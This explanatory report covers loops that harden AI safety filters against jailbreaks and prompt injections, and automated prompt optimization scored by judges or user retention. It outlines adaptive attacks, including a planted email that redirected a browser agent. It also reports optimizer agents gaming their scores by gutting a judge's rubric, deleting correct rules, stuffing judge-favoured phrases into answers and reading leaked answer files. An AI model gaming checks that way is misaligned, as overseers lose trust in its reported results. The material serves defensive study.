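A program can score an injection by checking whether the address was sent, but a jailbreak usually needs a judge to decide whether the reply was harmful. The team then generates many variants of each successful attack, because a filter can't learn much from a single example. The filter also needs examples of legitimate requests that resemble the attack, or it may learn to block everything written in that style.

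Unlike a courier strike, an attacker shifts the inputs on purpose. After a refusal, the attacker can reword the message, try again and reuse whatever gets through. This is also an optimization loop, scored by the team's filter, so it tends to find whatever the filter wrongly accepts. A filter that stops 99% of test attacks gives little protection if an attacker can easily find one of the other 1%.

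### Variants of known attacks

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a defence can learn from one example of an attack. For each of six published jailbreaking strategies, Llama 3.1 70B made 1,000 attempts to write a similar attack with a different harmful goal. Five defences then learned from the results. The best one fine-tuned an existing filter, Llama Guard 2. Averaged over three protected models, it cut the success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for "out-of-distribution" attacks.

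The second figure covers altered versions of the same six strategies. For example, one strategy hides the request in a code, and the filter learned from two codes and was tested on a third. For another strategy, the altered attack was just longer. Since the filter had seen an example of every strategy, the experiment can't show whether learning five would help against the sixth. Even with these modest alterations, attacks kept 6.4% of their original success rate, compared with 0.4% for attacks of the same kind as those the filter learned from. Filters made of text-matching rules lost much more of their effect on the altered versions.

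When Peng and colleagues trained the filter on copies of the one observed attack, 12% of test attacks succeeded. When they trained it on variants, making 1,000 attempts to generate them per strategy, about 1.3% succeeded.

The filter refused only slightly more legitimate requests than before, partly because the researchers set its threshold to match the old refusal rate. They measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT queries, and also used WildChat queries for training. They suspect this training helped keep the measured refusals low, so a team could see more wrong refusals on its own traffic.

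### Attacks of a new kind

Without retraining, a filter may miss a harmful request it would otherwise block if the request is disguised in a new way. In a preliminary test for *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), Llama Guard blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts. The rate fell to 50%, 20% and 12% with three kinds of disguise that were not in its training data.

Since April 2026, the security company Sangfor has retrained its production filter with a largely automated loop. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) follow the filter through six rounds of retraining, each aimed at a threat that had got past the previous version. They tested every version on all six threats, including those it had not yet been trained on, so the results show how much earlier rounds helped with later threats.

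The scores below are F1 × 100, where F1 = 2PR / (P + R), P is the share of blocked requests that are harmful, and R is the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks. A perfect filter scores 100.

| Threat, in order of training | Original filter | Just before its own round | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
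| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

For the last five threats, the earlier rounds together added an average of 6.7 points, and the threat's own round added 36.3. Hardening the filter against earlier threats therefore gave it only a little protection against later ones.

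Training carried over better within a family of attacks. Ming and colleagues built a separate test from a published attack that uses mathematical notation, and the score rose from 77.3 to 92.4 in the round that targeted that threat. The score on a similar role-play test rose from 88.6 to 98.0, but that test was easy, since a small public filter without this training already scored 97.8.

Each round uses about 4,000 synthetic examples, half of them legitimate. For gambling, the legitimate half consists of requests on the same subject, such as ones for material that discourages it. This seems to have kept wrong refusals low:

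| | Harmful requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling, original filter | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| Gambling, retrained | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Role-play, original filter | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Role-play, retrained | 97.7% | 1.7% |

Nearly all the improvement on role-play came from letting more legitimate requests through. The mix of training examples also mattered. When the researchers kept only the examples that were difficult for the old filter, the gambling filter wrongly blocked 8.8% of legitimate requests. These rates are for requests that resemble the threat, so they don't show how often the filters would wrongly block ordinary customers. Scores on six general safety benchmarks changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points over the six rounds.

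Sangfor's system closed 14 of 15 new threats in two months, usually within a day and with about two hours of human work. It failed on an attack in a language for which the models that wrote the examples had little data. A threat counted as closed if its score was at least 95 and no earlier threat's score fell by more than 5 points. The same tests were apparently used both to decide on releases and to produce the published scores, so the scores may be slightly too high. The count also doesn't show how well the filter works against an attacker who studies the new version and adapts.

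A loop can learn only from attacks it detects. Ming and colleagues also ran AdaptiveGuard, which retrains when its detector flags inputs as unusual. The two kinds of misinformation looked like ordinary text, so the detector never flagged them, and AdaptiveGuard scored 18.8 on the territorial kind.

Protection did extend to new families for one narrow kind of attack, attempts to make an application reveal its hidden instructions. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left one of four attack families out of training in each test, and its detector still caught 99.98% of the unseen family on average, with no false alarms. Each test had about 1,000 legitimate prompts, so an actual false alarm rate of up to about 0.3% would be consistent with the result. All four families pursue the same goal, which may make the unseen one easier to recognize.

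Broader detectors often look better than they are when the training and test attacks come from the same collections. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which leaving out a whole dataset lowered a standard measure of accuracy by several points, because many detectors had learned quirks of the datasets.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on Gemini

Google's experience with its Gemini models shows how misleading a fixed set of attacks can be. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that reads emails or calendar entries while its conversation contains private data, such as a passport number. An attack succeeded if the assistant passed the data on.

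The loop began with automated attackers finding prompt injections that worked against earlier models. Another model used these to write thousands more. Google then generated safe responses, in which the assistant ignored the injection and finished the user's task, and trained Gemini 2.5 on them. Google left some tools, including the calendar, out of the training data.

The first test used 1,799 prompts with injections that had been optimized against Gemini 2.0. They succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. All five tools in this test were new to the training, so the result looked like good evidence of generalization. The researchers then let three automated attackers practise on Gemini 2.5 itself (success rates in percent):

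| Automated attacker | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| B | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| C | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%, but a real attacker would choose the most effective method. Against that method, hardening roughly halved the risk for email, which was in the training data, and barely changed it for the calendar. The fixed test had included new tools but no attacks designed for the new model.

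Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made attacks written in natural language more effective.

In the calendar test, a warning in the prompt not to reveal private data reduced attack success more than retraining did. The warning cut attacker A's success rate on the unhardened Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, and combining it with Gemini 2.5 lowered the rate to 6.2%. The drawback is that users sometimes want the assistant to share private data with someone they trust.

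As evidence that hardening hadn't made Gemini 2.5 less useful, the researchers cite its score on a public leaderboard, which matched those of other top models. But the leaderboard covers general chat, so an assistant could easily score well on it and still sometimes refuse legitimate instructions about email.

### Twelve defences under attack

Other defences have had results similar to Gemini's on the calendar. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

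Several of these defences came from loops like the ones in this section. One used an optimizer to tune a protective prompt against recorded attacks, but adaptive attacks beat it at least 96% of the time. Another was a model trained on known injections. Attacks from a fixed benchmark succeeded against it 2% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Of four filters, three let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%. Nasr and colleagues note that the filters couldn't catch many of the successful injections without blocking far more legitimate text, because the injections looked harmless.

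The attackers had large computing budgets, and those attacking the filters could see each filter's confidence score, which a real product can hide. The study therefore shows that the defences can be broken, but not how often ordinary criminals would break them. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) uses weaker attackers, who get at most ten rounds of practice on the target or can only reuse attacks developed on another agent. It describes adaptive testing of web agents' defences as still limited in scope.

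A fixed set of attacks is good for finding failures. If last year's attacks still work, that is enough to show that the defence is weak. The set can also show whether an update has reintroduced an old vulnerability, and it allows a fair comparison between two filters at the same false alarm rate. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses published jailbreaks to check whether detectors cover known attack families evenly when false alarms are capped at 5% or 1% of legitimate traffic.

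Testing on a fixed set of attacks can't establish an upper limit on an attacker's success, because the attacks don't adapt to the defence. This limitation also applies to *DARWIN* (2026), whose filter caught 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine fixed benchmarks, although its training used an attacker that kept evolving.

Adaptive tests can also miss attacks that would work, because the search may be too short or try too narrow a range of attacks. In the Gemini study, attacks developed against an undefended model did better than adaptive ones in 8 of 24 comparisons, perhaps because the defended model gave the search less useful feedback. It therefore makes sense to test with both kinds.

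### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed, while generating new attacks throughout training produced real robustness, at least against the kinds of attack used. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar approach by OpenAI for its browser agent, which can read a user's email and act on websites. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. The model tries each injection on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that beat it and uses the traces to improve its other safeguards.

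In one example, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. OpenAI released a hardened version to all Atlas users but published no success rates from before or after in its account, so readers can't tell from it how much safer the agent became. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reported measurements seven months later. GPT-Red is an attacking model that trained alongside a group of defending models, so it had to find new attacks as they improved. On scenarios absent from its training, it successfully attacked the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. In Nasr and colleagues' study the year before, people had still done better than automated search. In one comparison, they succeeded in every scenario, while the search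 succeeded in 69%.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The success rate of one class of attack fell from more than 95% against GPT-5.1 to below 10%, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Because GPT-Red also produced the training attacks, the 0.05% doesn't show how the model would do against an unfamiliar attacker. GPT-Red can revise an attack after seeing a response, but it finished training before GPT-5.6 learned to resist it. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 from the start would be a harder test.

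Other, stronger injections did better, and about 3.8% of them still succeeded, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 32% chance of at least one success in 10 tries and a 98% chance in 100. Real attempts are probably not independent, since some situations are easier to attack than others, but repeated attempts still improve an attacker's chances.

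OpenAI says its tests found no increase in GPT-5.6's refusals of legitimate requests, but it gives no figures. The technical paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), adds that the attacker had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI will keep using human testers for images and multi-turn conversations.

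## Field reports from loops scored by a judge

Laboratory experiments usually start with correct labels and working code, but deployed loops may not. Wrong labels or faulty code can raise the score as easily as a mistake by the judge can. Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes such faults in loops that ran for several months in 2026. Dropbox, LinkedIn and DoorDash have also published accounts, mostly about what improved.

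### Wahi's loop

Wahi's loops rewrote prompts for three kinds of work, tested on ten suites of 9 to 100 cases:

- Two suites cover commercial contracts. A judge decides whether the application's edits or findings meet a written description of the right answer.
- Seven cover compliance with company policy. The application has to classify a contract clause, quote the offending words and explain the problem. Fixed rules score the first two, and a judge compares the explanation with a human reviewer's.
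- One covers code quality. Here the loop improved the judge itself, which rates 54 code repositories from 1 to 5.

Four agents share the work of changing a prompt, and none can both propose a change and apply it. A critic reads the failed search cases and diagnoses the cause, but may not suggest wording. An optimizer, which here means only the model that writes edits, drafts a small patch. A teacher reviews the patch and can reject it, but can't write one. An orchestrator, the only agent with access to files and tools, runs the tests and applies the patch.

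The orchestrator applies a patch p to the current prompt S only if M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1, where M is the result of some mechanical checks and T is the teacher's verdict. It then reruns the search cases and keeps the patch only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S),

where R is the pass rate and S ⊕ p is the patched prompt. The teacher can't rescue a patch that fails the mechanical checks.

This rule has weak points. A tie counts as a pass, so edits that fix nothing can accumulate in the prompt. R comes from a single run on the same cases the critic has just read, with no separate validation set. Rerunning an unchanged suite usually moved the result by at most one case, but on the smallest suite one case is worth 11 points. The optimizer can also revise a rejected patch up to three times using the teacher's objections, and Wahi acknowledges that it may learn to get the teacher's approval instead of improving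 the patch.

### Scores that rose for the wrong reasons

In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced the code judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge answered in ordinary prose without the fields the parser needed, so the parser filled in a rating of 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the old judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The loop promoted the broken prompt, and nobody noticed the problem until a person reviewed the result.

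A constant rating says nothing about which code is better, but average error doesn't penalize that. Cohen's kappa does. It is defined as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often the judge and a person agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each rating. A judge that always answers 3 gets a κ of zero.

Another failure began in a program that turned reviewers' comments into labels. If the program couldn't find a certain piece of text in a record, it marked the clause as acceptable, even where the reviewer had described a violation. As a result, when the application correctly reported that one agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, the report was scored as a false alarm. The loop then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which improved the score but made the application worse. A held-out set labelled by the same program would have contained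 the same kind of error. Comparing a sample of labels with the reviewers' comments would have exposed it.

The optimizer also found that the judge scored explanations higher when they used certain terms. It told the application to open every explanation with set phrases full of those terms, and the reasoning score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. Wahi reports that the application became no more precise at finding defects, but gives no figures for precision. The size of the increase is also uncertain. None of the compliance suites has more than 19 cases, and in a suite that small, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13. No number of passes out of 13 gives 80%, so if both scores come from one suite, they must cover different numbers of cases.

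The largest false scores came from agents that could read files left over from earlier evaluations, which included the expected answers. These agents scored 100% on the 47 contract-analysis cases, compared with 68.1% after Wahi deleted the files and removed the agents' tools. The false score was also 100% on five other suites, where clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

A badly written test case revealed the cheating. The agents had passed it even though its expected answer treated a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation, which no honest reading would produce. The clean scores may be somewhat too low, because removing the tools caused other problems. In one clean baseline, four cases timed out because the prompt required the agent to read a reference file that it could no longer open.

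### Six rounds with a judge

The code judge was too kind to tidy code. For example, it gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that never released memory and would crash under heavy load, while a human expert gave it 1. Wahi tried to correct this over six rounds. The numbers of exact matches below are calculated from the published percentages:

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches, out of 54 | Average error |
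|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the ratings | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on the rating for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on the rating for leaks in user-interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the rating | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewriting a judge's instructions eventually stops improving it, but that requiring it to explain its reasoning before it gives a number can improve it further. The evidence is thin, because each round was run only once and the last round gained five repositories over the fifth round but only three over the original judge. Also, senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 repositories. The reference ratings for the other 39 came from another model, which Wahi had tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' ratings on average.

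Other studies don't support a general rule. In *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality*, Tseng, Akgun and Liu (2026) had GPT-5.1 rate questions for a statistics course on several scales, including openness, or how freely a student can answer. On openness, the judge matched human raters on 55.7% of questions with the original scoring guide, 63.0% when it also explained its reasoning before rating, 83.3% with a clearer guide, and 94.5% with both changes. The new guide gave examples and an explicit decision rule for each level, so Wahi's rewrites may have failed because of what they contained. But each guide was tested on a different set of questions, and the human raters used the new guide too, so part of the improvement may not come from better judging.

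In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the judge agreed better with people when it gave the score first, the opposite of Wahi's result. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges with and without a written explanation. Most became less consistent without one, although a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly on hard comparisons. A team can easily test both orders on its own labelled cases.

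Wahi's judge also looked far better on the cases used to tune it. It matched the human rating on 12 of 15 repositories (80%), but its agreement was only 51.9% on all 54. If the 54 include those 15, it matched 16 of the other 39 (41%). Some of this drop is selection gap, and some may come from the change of rater, since people rated the 15 and a model rated most of the rest.

LinkedIn's results show how unstable such figures are even with more cases. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, built an optimizer that writes its own code to analyze a judge's errors, and used it on judges for a hiring assistant. They then split 130 validation cases into two halves and scored the finished prompts on each:

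| What the judge checks | κ on one half | κ on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Employment type | 0.820 | 0.377 |
| Job location | 0.845 | 0.594 |
| Unsound inferences | 0.895 | 0.979 |

Lu and colleagues call the second half held out, but don't make clear whether the optimizer used all 130 cases to choose its prompts. Chance differences between the halves must explain part of the pattern, because GEPA's prompt for employment type scored higher on the second half (0.691) than on the first (0.480). With 65 cases, κ is too imprecise to show how far a judge has overfitted, and Wahi tuned on only 15 cases.

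### Safeguards and rejections

After these failures, Wahi ran the agents without access to old results and added several safeguards, including mechanical checks that reject a patch if it makes more than two edits, adds more than one example, tells the application to use tools, or breaks the output format. The limit on edits rises to five if the critic calls for a larger restructuring.

In suites with at least 20 cases, the orchestrator chooses a held-out set before the first round and never changes it. The other agents see nothing from these cases, and the orchestrator reads only their overall pass rate. It warns if the pass rate rises on the search cases but not on the held-out ones.

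Wahi also recommends adding to each suite a case that no honest agent can pass, modelled on the one about the full stop, and auditing any agent that gets a perfect score. This can reveal cheating by methods nobody has thought of, although an agent that deliberately failed the planted case would avoid the audit.

To catch memorization, the teacher rejects any patch that copies about ten or more consecutive words from a search case, and checks whether each new rule would still be correct if the team replaced every test case. A rule that sets a maximum contract length passes if the number comes from the company's policy, but not if it was inferred from three failed cases. The two rules can be worded identically, so telling them apart requires knowing where the number came from.

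Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counts 13 occasions on which the automatic safeguards stopped or reversed a change:

- The pass rate fell after a patch, and the orchestrator reversed it (six).
- A patch told the application to use tools (three).
- A patch contained too many examples (two).
- A patch replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder (one).
- An agent passed an impossible case (one).

The total overstates what the safeguards achieved. The placeholder was the gutted prompt, which Wahi says only a person caught. The two patches with too many examples seem to have followed the optimizer's written instructions, which allowed three examples, while the check allowed only one.

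The six reversals are the most useful entries. The teacher had approved all six patches, including one that cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, consistent with a fall from eight passes out of nine to three. Rerunning the tests revealed the problems the teacher had missed, and an ordinary acceptance gate would have caught them too.

### A gain of two held-out cases

Wahi defends only one claim about generalization. On the largest suite, which has 100 contract-editing cases, a round of optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 search cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi argues that gains this similar are unlikely to be a coincidence.

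The held-out gain of 10.5 points is two cases out of 19. Each case counts for 5.3 points, so the gain could not have been any closer to 11.1. If exactly two cases changed and the patch was equally likely to help or harm each, there was a one-in-four chance that both would improve. The gain of nine search cases is too large to be explained by variation between runs, so the patch probably had some effect. But two held-out cases are too few to tell whether its effect on new contracts is closer to 2 points or 20.

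The comparison also measures only the selection gap. The held-out contracts came from the same collection as the search cases, and the same kind of judge scored both. If the patch had led the application to use phrases the judge scores highly, both scores would have risen. Ratings by a contract lawyer on the 19 cases, before and after the patch, would have tested for this.

Larger held-out sets take a lot of tokens to run. In this run, diagnosing the failures and writing and reviewing the patch took about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests took about 45 million. Most of Wahi's other held-out sets have four to eight cases, and suites with fewer than 20 cases have no held-out set.

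Wahi wrote the paper alone, used only one family of models, and can't release the data. The paper is therefore much better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen.

### Dropbox Dash

Dropbox's assistant, Dash, searches a company's files and messages and answers questions about them. Dropbox tuned its judges first, then the assistant.

Dash's relevance judge rates from 1 to 5 how relevant a document is to a query, and its ratings help train the search engine. In *Engineering VP Josh Clemm on how we use knowledge graphs*, Clemm (2026) reports that the judge's first prompt disagreed with engineers' labels 8% of the time. A stronger model, automatic lookup of company jargon and prompt optimization then reduced the disagreement, but Clemm doesn't say by how much. *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes moving the judge to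 cheaper models with the optimizers GEPA and MIPROv2. *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) covers the Dash assistant.

| What Dropbox tuned | Reported result | Data | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance judge on gpt-oss-120b | Error fell from 8.83 to 4.86 on a scale of 0 to 100 | Staff ratings of internal documents | Number of ratings, and whether the final test used separate cases |
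| Relevance judge on gemma-3-12b | Error fell from 46.88 to 17.26, and unreadable answers from 358 to 9 | 856 answers | Error on the readable answers, and whether the test used separate cases |
| Judges of chat answers | Closer agreement with people | A small set of internal chats rated by staff | Agreement before and after |
| The chat assistant's prompt | 26% fewer incomplete answers and 13% fewer missed key points after launch | Replayed internal chats, then the launched product | Number of chats, starting rates, and who or what scored the launch |

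Dropbox measures the relevance judge's error as the average squared difference between its rating and the human rating. The largest possible squared difference is 16, so if Dropbox scaled that maximum to 100, the typical error on gpt-oss-120b fell from about 1.2 points to 0.9. Part of the gain came from replacing a prompt that engineers had written for a different model. Some of it may also be luck, because Wang and Meyerzon report the best of the optimized prompts.

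Dropbox saw overfitting in early trials. GEPA copied keywords, usernames and whole phrases from the search cases into the prompt, which helped on those cases but not on others. It also sometimes changed the rating scale to 1–3 or 1–4. Dropbox then added instructions against both.

The improvement on gemma-3-12b may be entirely due to formatting. Dropbox counted an unreadable answer as fully wrong, a rule that would have stopped Wahi's gutted prompt. If "fully wrong" means an error of 100, the 358 unreadable answers contributed 41.8 of the original 46.88, and the average error of the readable answers rose from about 8.7 to about 16.4 after optimization. The judge didn't necessarily become worse at rating any particular document, because the newly readable answers may concern harder ones. But the lower total isn't evidence that its ratings became more accurate. Dropbox decided the model was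 too weak for its most demanding uses.

Dropbox allowed much smaller changes to the judge already in production. People wrote short explanations of the judge's errors, the team condensed them into one-line rules, and the optimizer could only choose which rules to include. A library of 20 rules would allow only about a million combinations. This gives the optimizer far fewer ways to fit the search cases by chance than if it wrote the prompt itself.

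The human ratings may not represent the judge's real work. Meyerzon (2026), in *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance*, explains that Dropbox staff rate only internal documents, never customers'. The judge then produces hundreds of thousands or even millions of ratings, and it can also process customers' content. If the judge does worse on another company's jargon, the staff ratings won't show it. Dropbox also prioritizes human review of cases where users' clicks contradict the judge, such as a document that people keep opening despite a low rating. This finds errors efficiently, but it makes the measured error a poor estimate of the error on ordinary searches.

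For the assistant, GEPA replayed past internal chats with each new prompt and used the tuned judges' scores and comments to write the next one. Jumani and Meyerzon compared new and old prompts on the same chats and tested the differences for statistical significance, but they don't publish the test results.

The 26% reduction is hard to interpret without a starting rate. It could mean a fall from 40% of answers to 29.6%, or from 10% to 7.4%. Detecting the larger change reliably would take about 330 chats per version, and the smaller one about 1,800. Jumani and Meyerzon also don't say whether the old and new prompts ran side by side after the launch, so a change in what people asked could have contributed to the reduction.

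The launch figures may come from a judge. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes a system that scores a sample of Dash's live traffic with the same metrics and logic as its tests. If Dropbox used that system here, the same judges guided the optimization and measured its success, so some of the gain could be overfitting to the judges. A preference for long answers, a common bias in judges, can't explain the improvement, because the new answers were 9.8% shorter on average. Human ratings of a few hundred answers from each version would resolve much of the remaining uncertainty about overfitting.

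### DoorDash's grocery assistant

DoorDash and the company Metis used a much larger held-out set than Wahi's. Their assistant fills a grocery cart through conversation, with a main agent directing several specialized ones. In *Build, Judge, Optimize*, Herrera, Sheth and colleagues (2026) first used GEPA to bring a judge closer to human reviewers. The paper gives two different sets of figures for the judge's agreement with them, a rise from 84.1% to 91.4% and a rise from 88.47% to 93.45%. They then used this judge to optimize the assistant. Optimizing each agent's prompt separately gave a score of 77.1% on 238 held-out conversations, and optimizing all the prompts together gave 84.7%.

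With 238 conversations, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But Herrera and colleagues don't report a score for the original prompts, so the comparison shows which optimizer did better but not how much either one helped. Among the separately optimized agents, only the one that searches for customers' preferences didn't improve on the test cases, so it appears to have overfitted. The joint method also accepts or rejects prompts based on their scores on held-out conversations, and it isn't clear that these were different from the 238.

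The same judge guided the optimization and scored the result. It was weakest on personalization, where it still disagreed with people on about 20% of checks after tuning, and the joint method's lead there was 6.8 points. The test reused the real customer's next message when the new assistant acted as the old one had. Otherwise, a language model wrote the customer's message. Herrera and colleagues report no results from live shoppers.

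## Field reports from loops scored by user behaviour

A team can do without a judge if it randomly assigns users to different versions of its application and counts what they do next. In such an A/B test, the conversations are new, and a holiday or a courier strike affects every version alike. But the team sees only the behaviour it counts while the test runs.

### Eight cycles on a mental-health chatbot

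The most informative published case is Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe eight cycles of automatic changes to its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The score was next-day retention, the share of users who came back the following day. Each cycle went like this:

1. AI agents analyse the conversations held under the current prompt. One agent lists suspected faults, others run code to count how often each fault occurs, and a third group writes complete new prompts to fix the confirmed ones.
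2. Clinical experts review the new prompts and let between one and three of them through.
3. For about 48 hours, the company randomly assigns incoming users to the current prompt or one of the new ones.
4. An automatic check measures how often each version's messages break safety rules or are sycophantic, meaning that they flatter the user or agree too readily. A prompt that does worse than the current one on either measure is out.
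5. Of the remaining prompts, the one with the largest rise in retention becomes the current prompt. If none has raised it, the current prompt stays.

Running the agents took about an hour and cost $66 on average, so the two-day test limits how fast the loop can go.

In cycle 4, the check in step 4 ruled out a prompt that called for shorter replies. The prompt did acceptably on retention, but 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% under the current prompt. Retention scores alone would have given no reason to reject it.

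Seven of the eight cycles produced a winner:

| Cycle | Change | Measured rise in retention | Chance that it beat the old prompt | Rise after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First automatically written prompt | 5.91% | 88% | 1.63% |
| 2 | Slower pace in the first session | 2.45% | 82% | 1.48% |
| 3 | None | | | |
| 4 | Slower pace, no jargon | 1.52% | 63% | 1.10% |
| 5 | Honest over agreeable | 5.12% | 98% | 2.56% |
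| 6 | Distinctive writing voice | 1.77% | 77% | 1.30% |
| 7 | More variety between replies | 3.09% | 92% | 1.91% |
| 8 | "Active identity construction" | 6.53% | 98% | 2.53% |

Only cycles 5 and 8 are convincing individually. In the other five, the 95% interval for the change includes zero.

### From 29.4% to 13.2%

Multiplying the measured gains together (1.0591 × 1.0245 × 1.0152 and so on) gives a total rise of 29.4%. Keeping the prompt with the best result in each cycle inflates this figure, an effect known as the winner's curse. Zhu and colleagues corrected for it in three steps.

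The 19 new prompts tested over the eight cycles raised retention by an estimated 1.02% on average. Their true effects had an estimated standard deviation s of about 1.88 points, while the standard error e of a single measurement was typically 3.05 points. Roughly three quarters of the variance in measured effects was therefore noise.

They then multiplied each winner's lead over the average by s² / (s² + e²), where e is the standard error. In cycle 8, e was 3.07, so the fraction was 0.27. The measured rise of 6.53% was 5.51 points above the average of 1.02%, so the corrected rise is 1.02 + 0.27 × 5.51, or about 2.5%. In cycle 1, e was 5.00, so the winning prompt's lead shrank to 12% of its measured size.

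They then multiplied the corrected gains to get a total of 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. As a check, they simulated the selection in each cycle 200,000 times and subtracted the average overstatement from the measured result, which gave a total of 11.1%.

Zhu and colleagues say their interval is slightly too narrow because it treats the estimates from the first step as exact, but the problem may be more than slight. Seven promotions worth 1.02% each would compound to 7.4%, so over half of the corrected gain comes from the estimate that the average candidate helps. With only 19 noisy candidates, that average has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Including this uncertainty widens the interval to roughly 1% to 27%. The new prompts probably raised retention, but the size of the gain is quite uncertain.

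### New conversations, short tests

The company tested each prompt on later conversations than the ones the agents used to write it, which addresses the selection gap. Running eight cycles also exposed the loop to some change in who used Ash and what they talked about.

It is less clear that the gains last. Slingshot kept no users on the original prompt throughout, because its policy is not to leave people on a prompt it strongly believes is worse. The 13.2% therefore depends on the gain from two days in cycle 1 still holding at the end of cycle 8. Retention among all users rose by 13.7% over the same period, but the app was changing in other ways too, and Zhu and colleagues don't treat the rise as confirmation. A single test of the first prompt against the last would be much stronger evidence. If 40% of users normally came back the next day, about 1,400 users per version would be enough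 to detect a 13.2% rise reliably.

The deployment also can't show that Ash needed such an elaborate optimizer, since no simpler one ran beside it. On three public benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues compared the agents with a random search and a genetic algorithm, both of which saw summaries of the errors but couldn't run code. Each method came first once:

| Benchmark | Test cases | Random search | Genetic algorithm | Agents |
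|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing financial formulas | 200 | 85.5% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| Labelling financial terms | 441 | 77.5% | 76.2% | 76.5% |
| Multi-step tasks in simulated apps | 168 | 78.0% | 79.8% | 79.2% |

The winner's lead was only one to four test cases on each benchmark. On the labelling task, the agents' prompt grew to about 12,000 tokens, four times the length of the others, and scored highest on the training cases but not on the test cases.

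### Retention as a stand-in for wellbeing

People use Ash to feel better, and coming back the next day is at best indirect evidence that they feel better. Zhu and colleagues give three reasons for choosing retention. The app records it automatically, whereas symptom surveys are a burden and miss people who have left. Heavier users of Ash also show more improvement in depression. Finally, the company can't measure long-term benefits without enough returning users.

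*Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users* (Wolfe, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence for the second argument. Only 298 of those users filled in a depression questionnaire both at the start and three weeks later, and among them, heavier users improved more. The same pattern appeared in 23,813 users whose depression scores were predicted by a model. The heaviest users in that group improved by 0.54 standard deviations, and those who dropped out early improved by 0.13. Even so, Wolfe and colleagues caution against using the number of sessions as the main measure of engagement.

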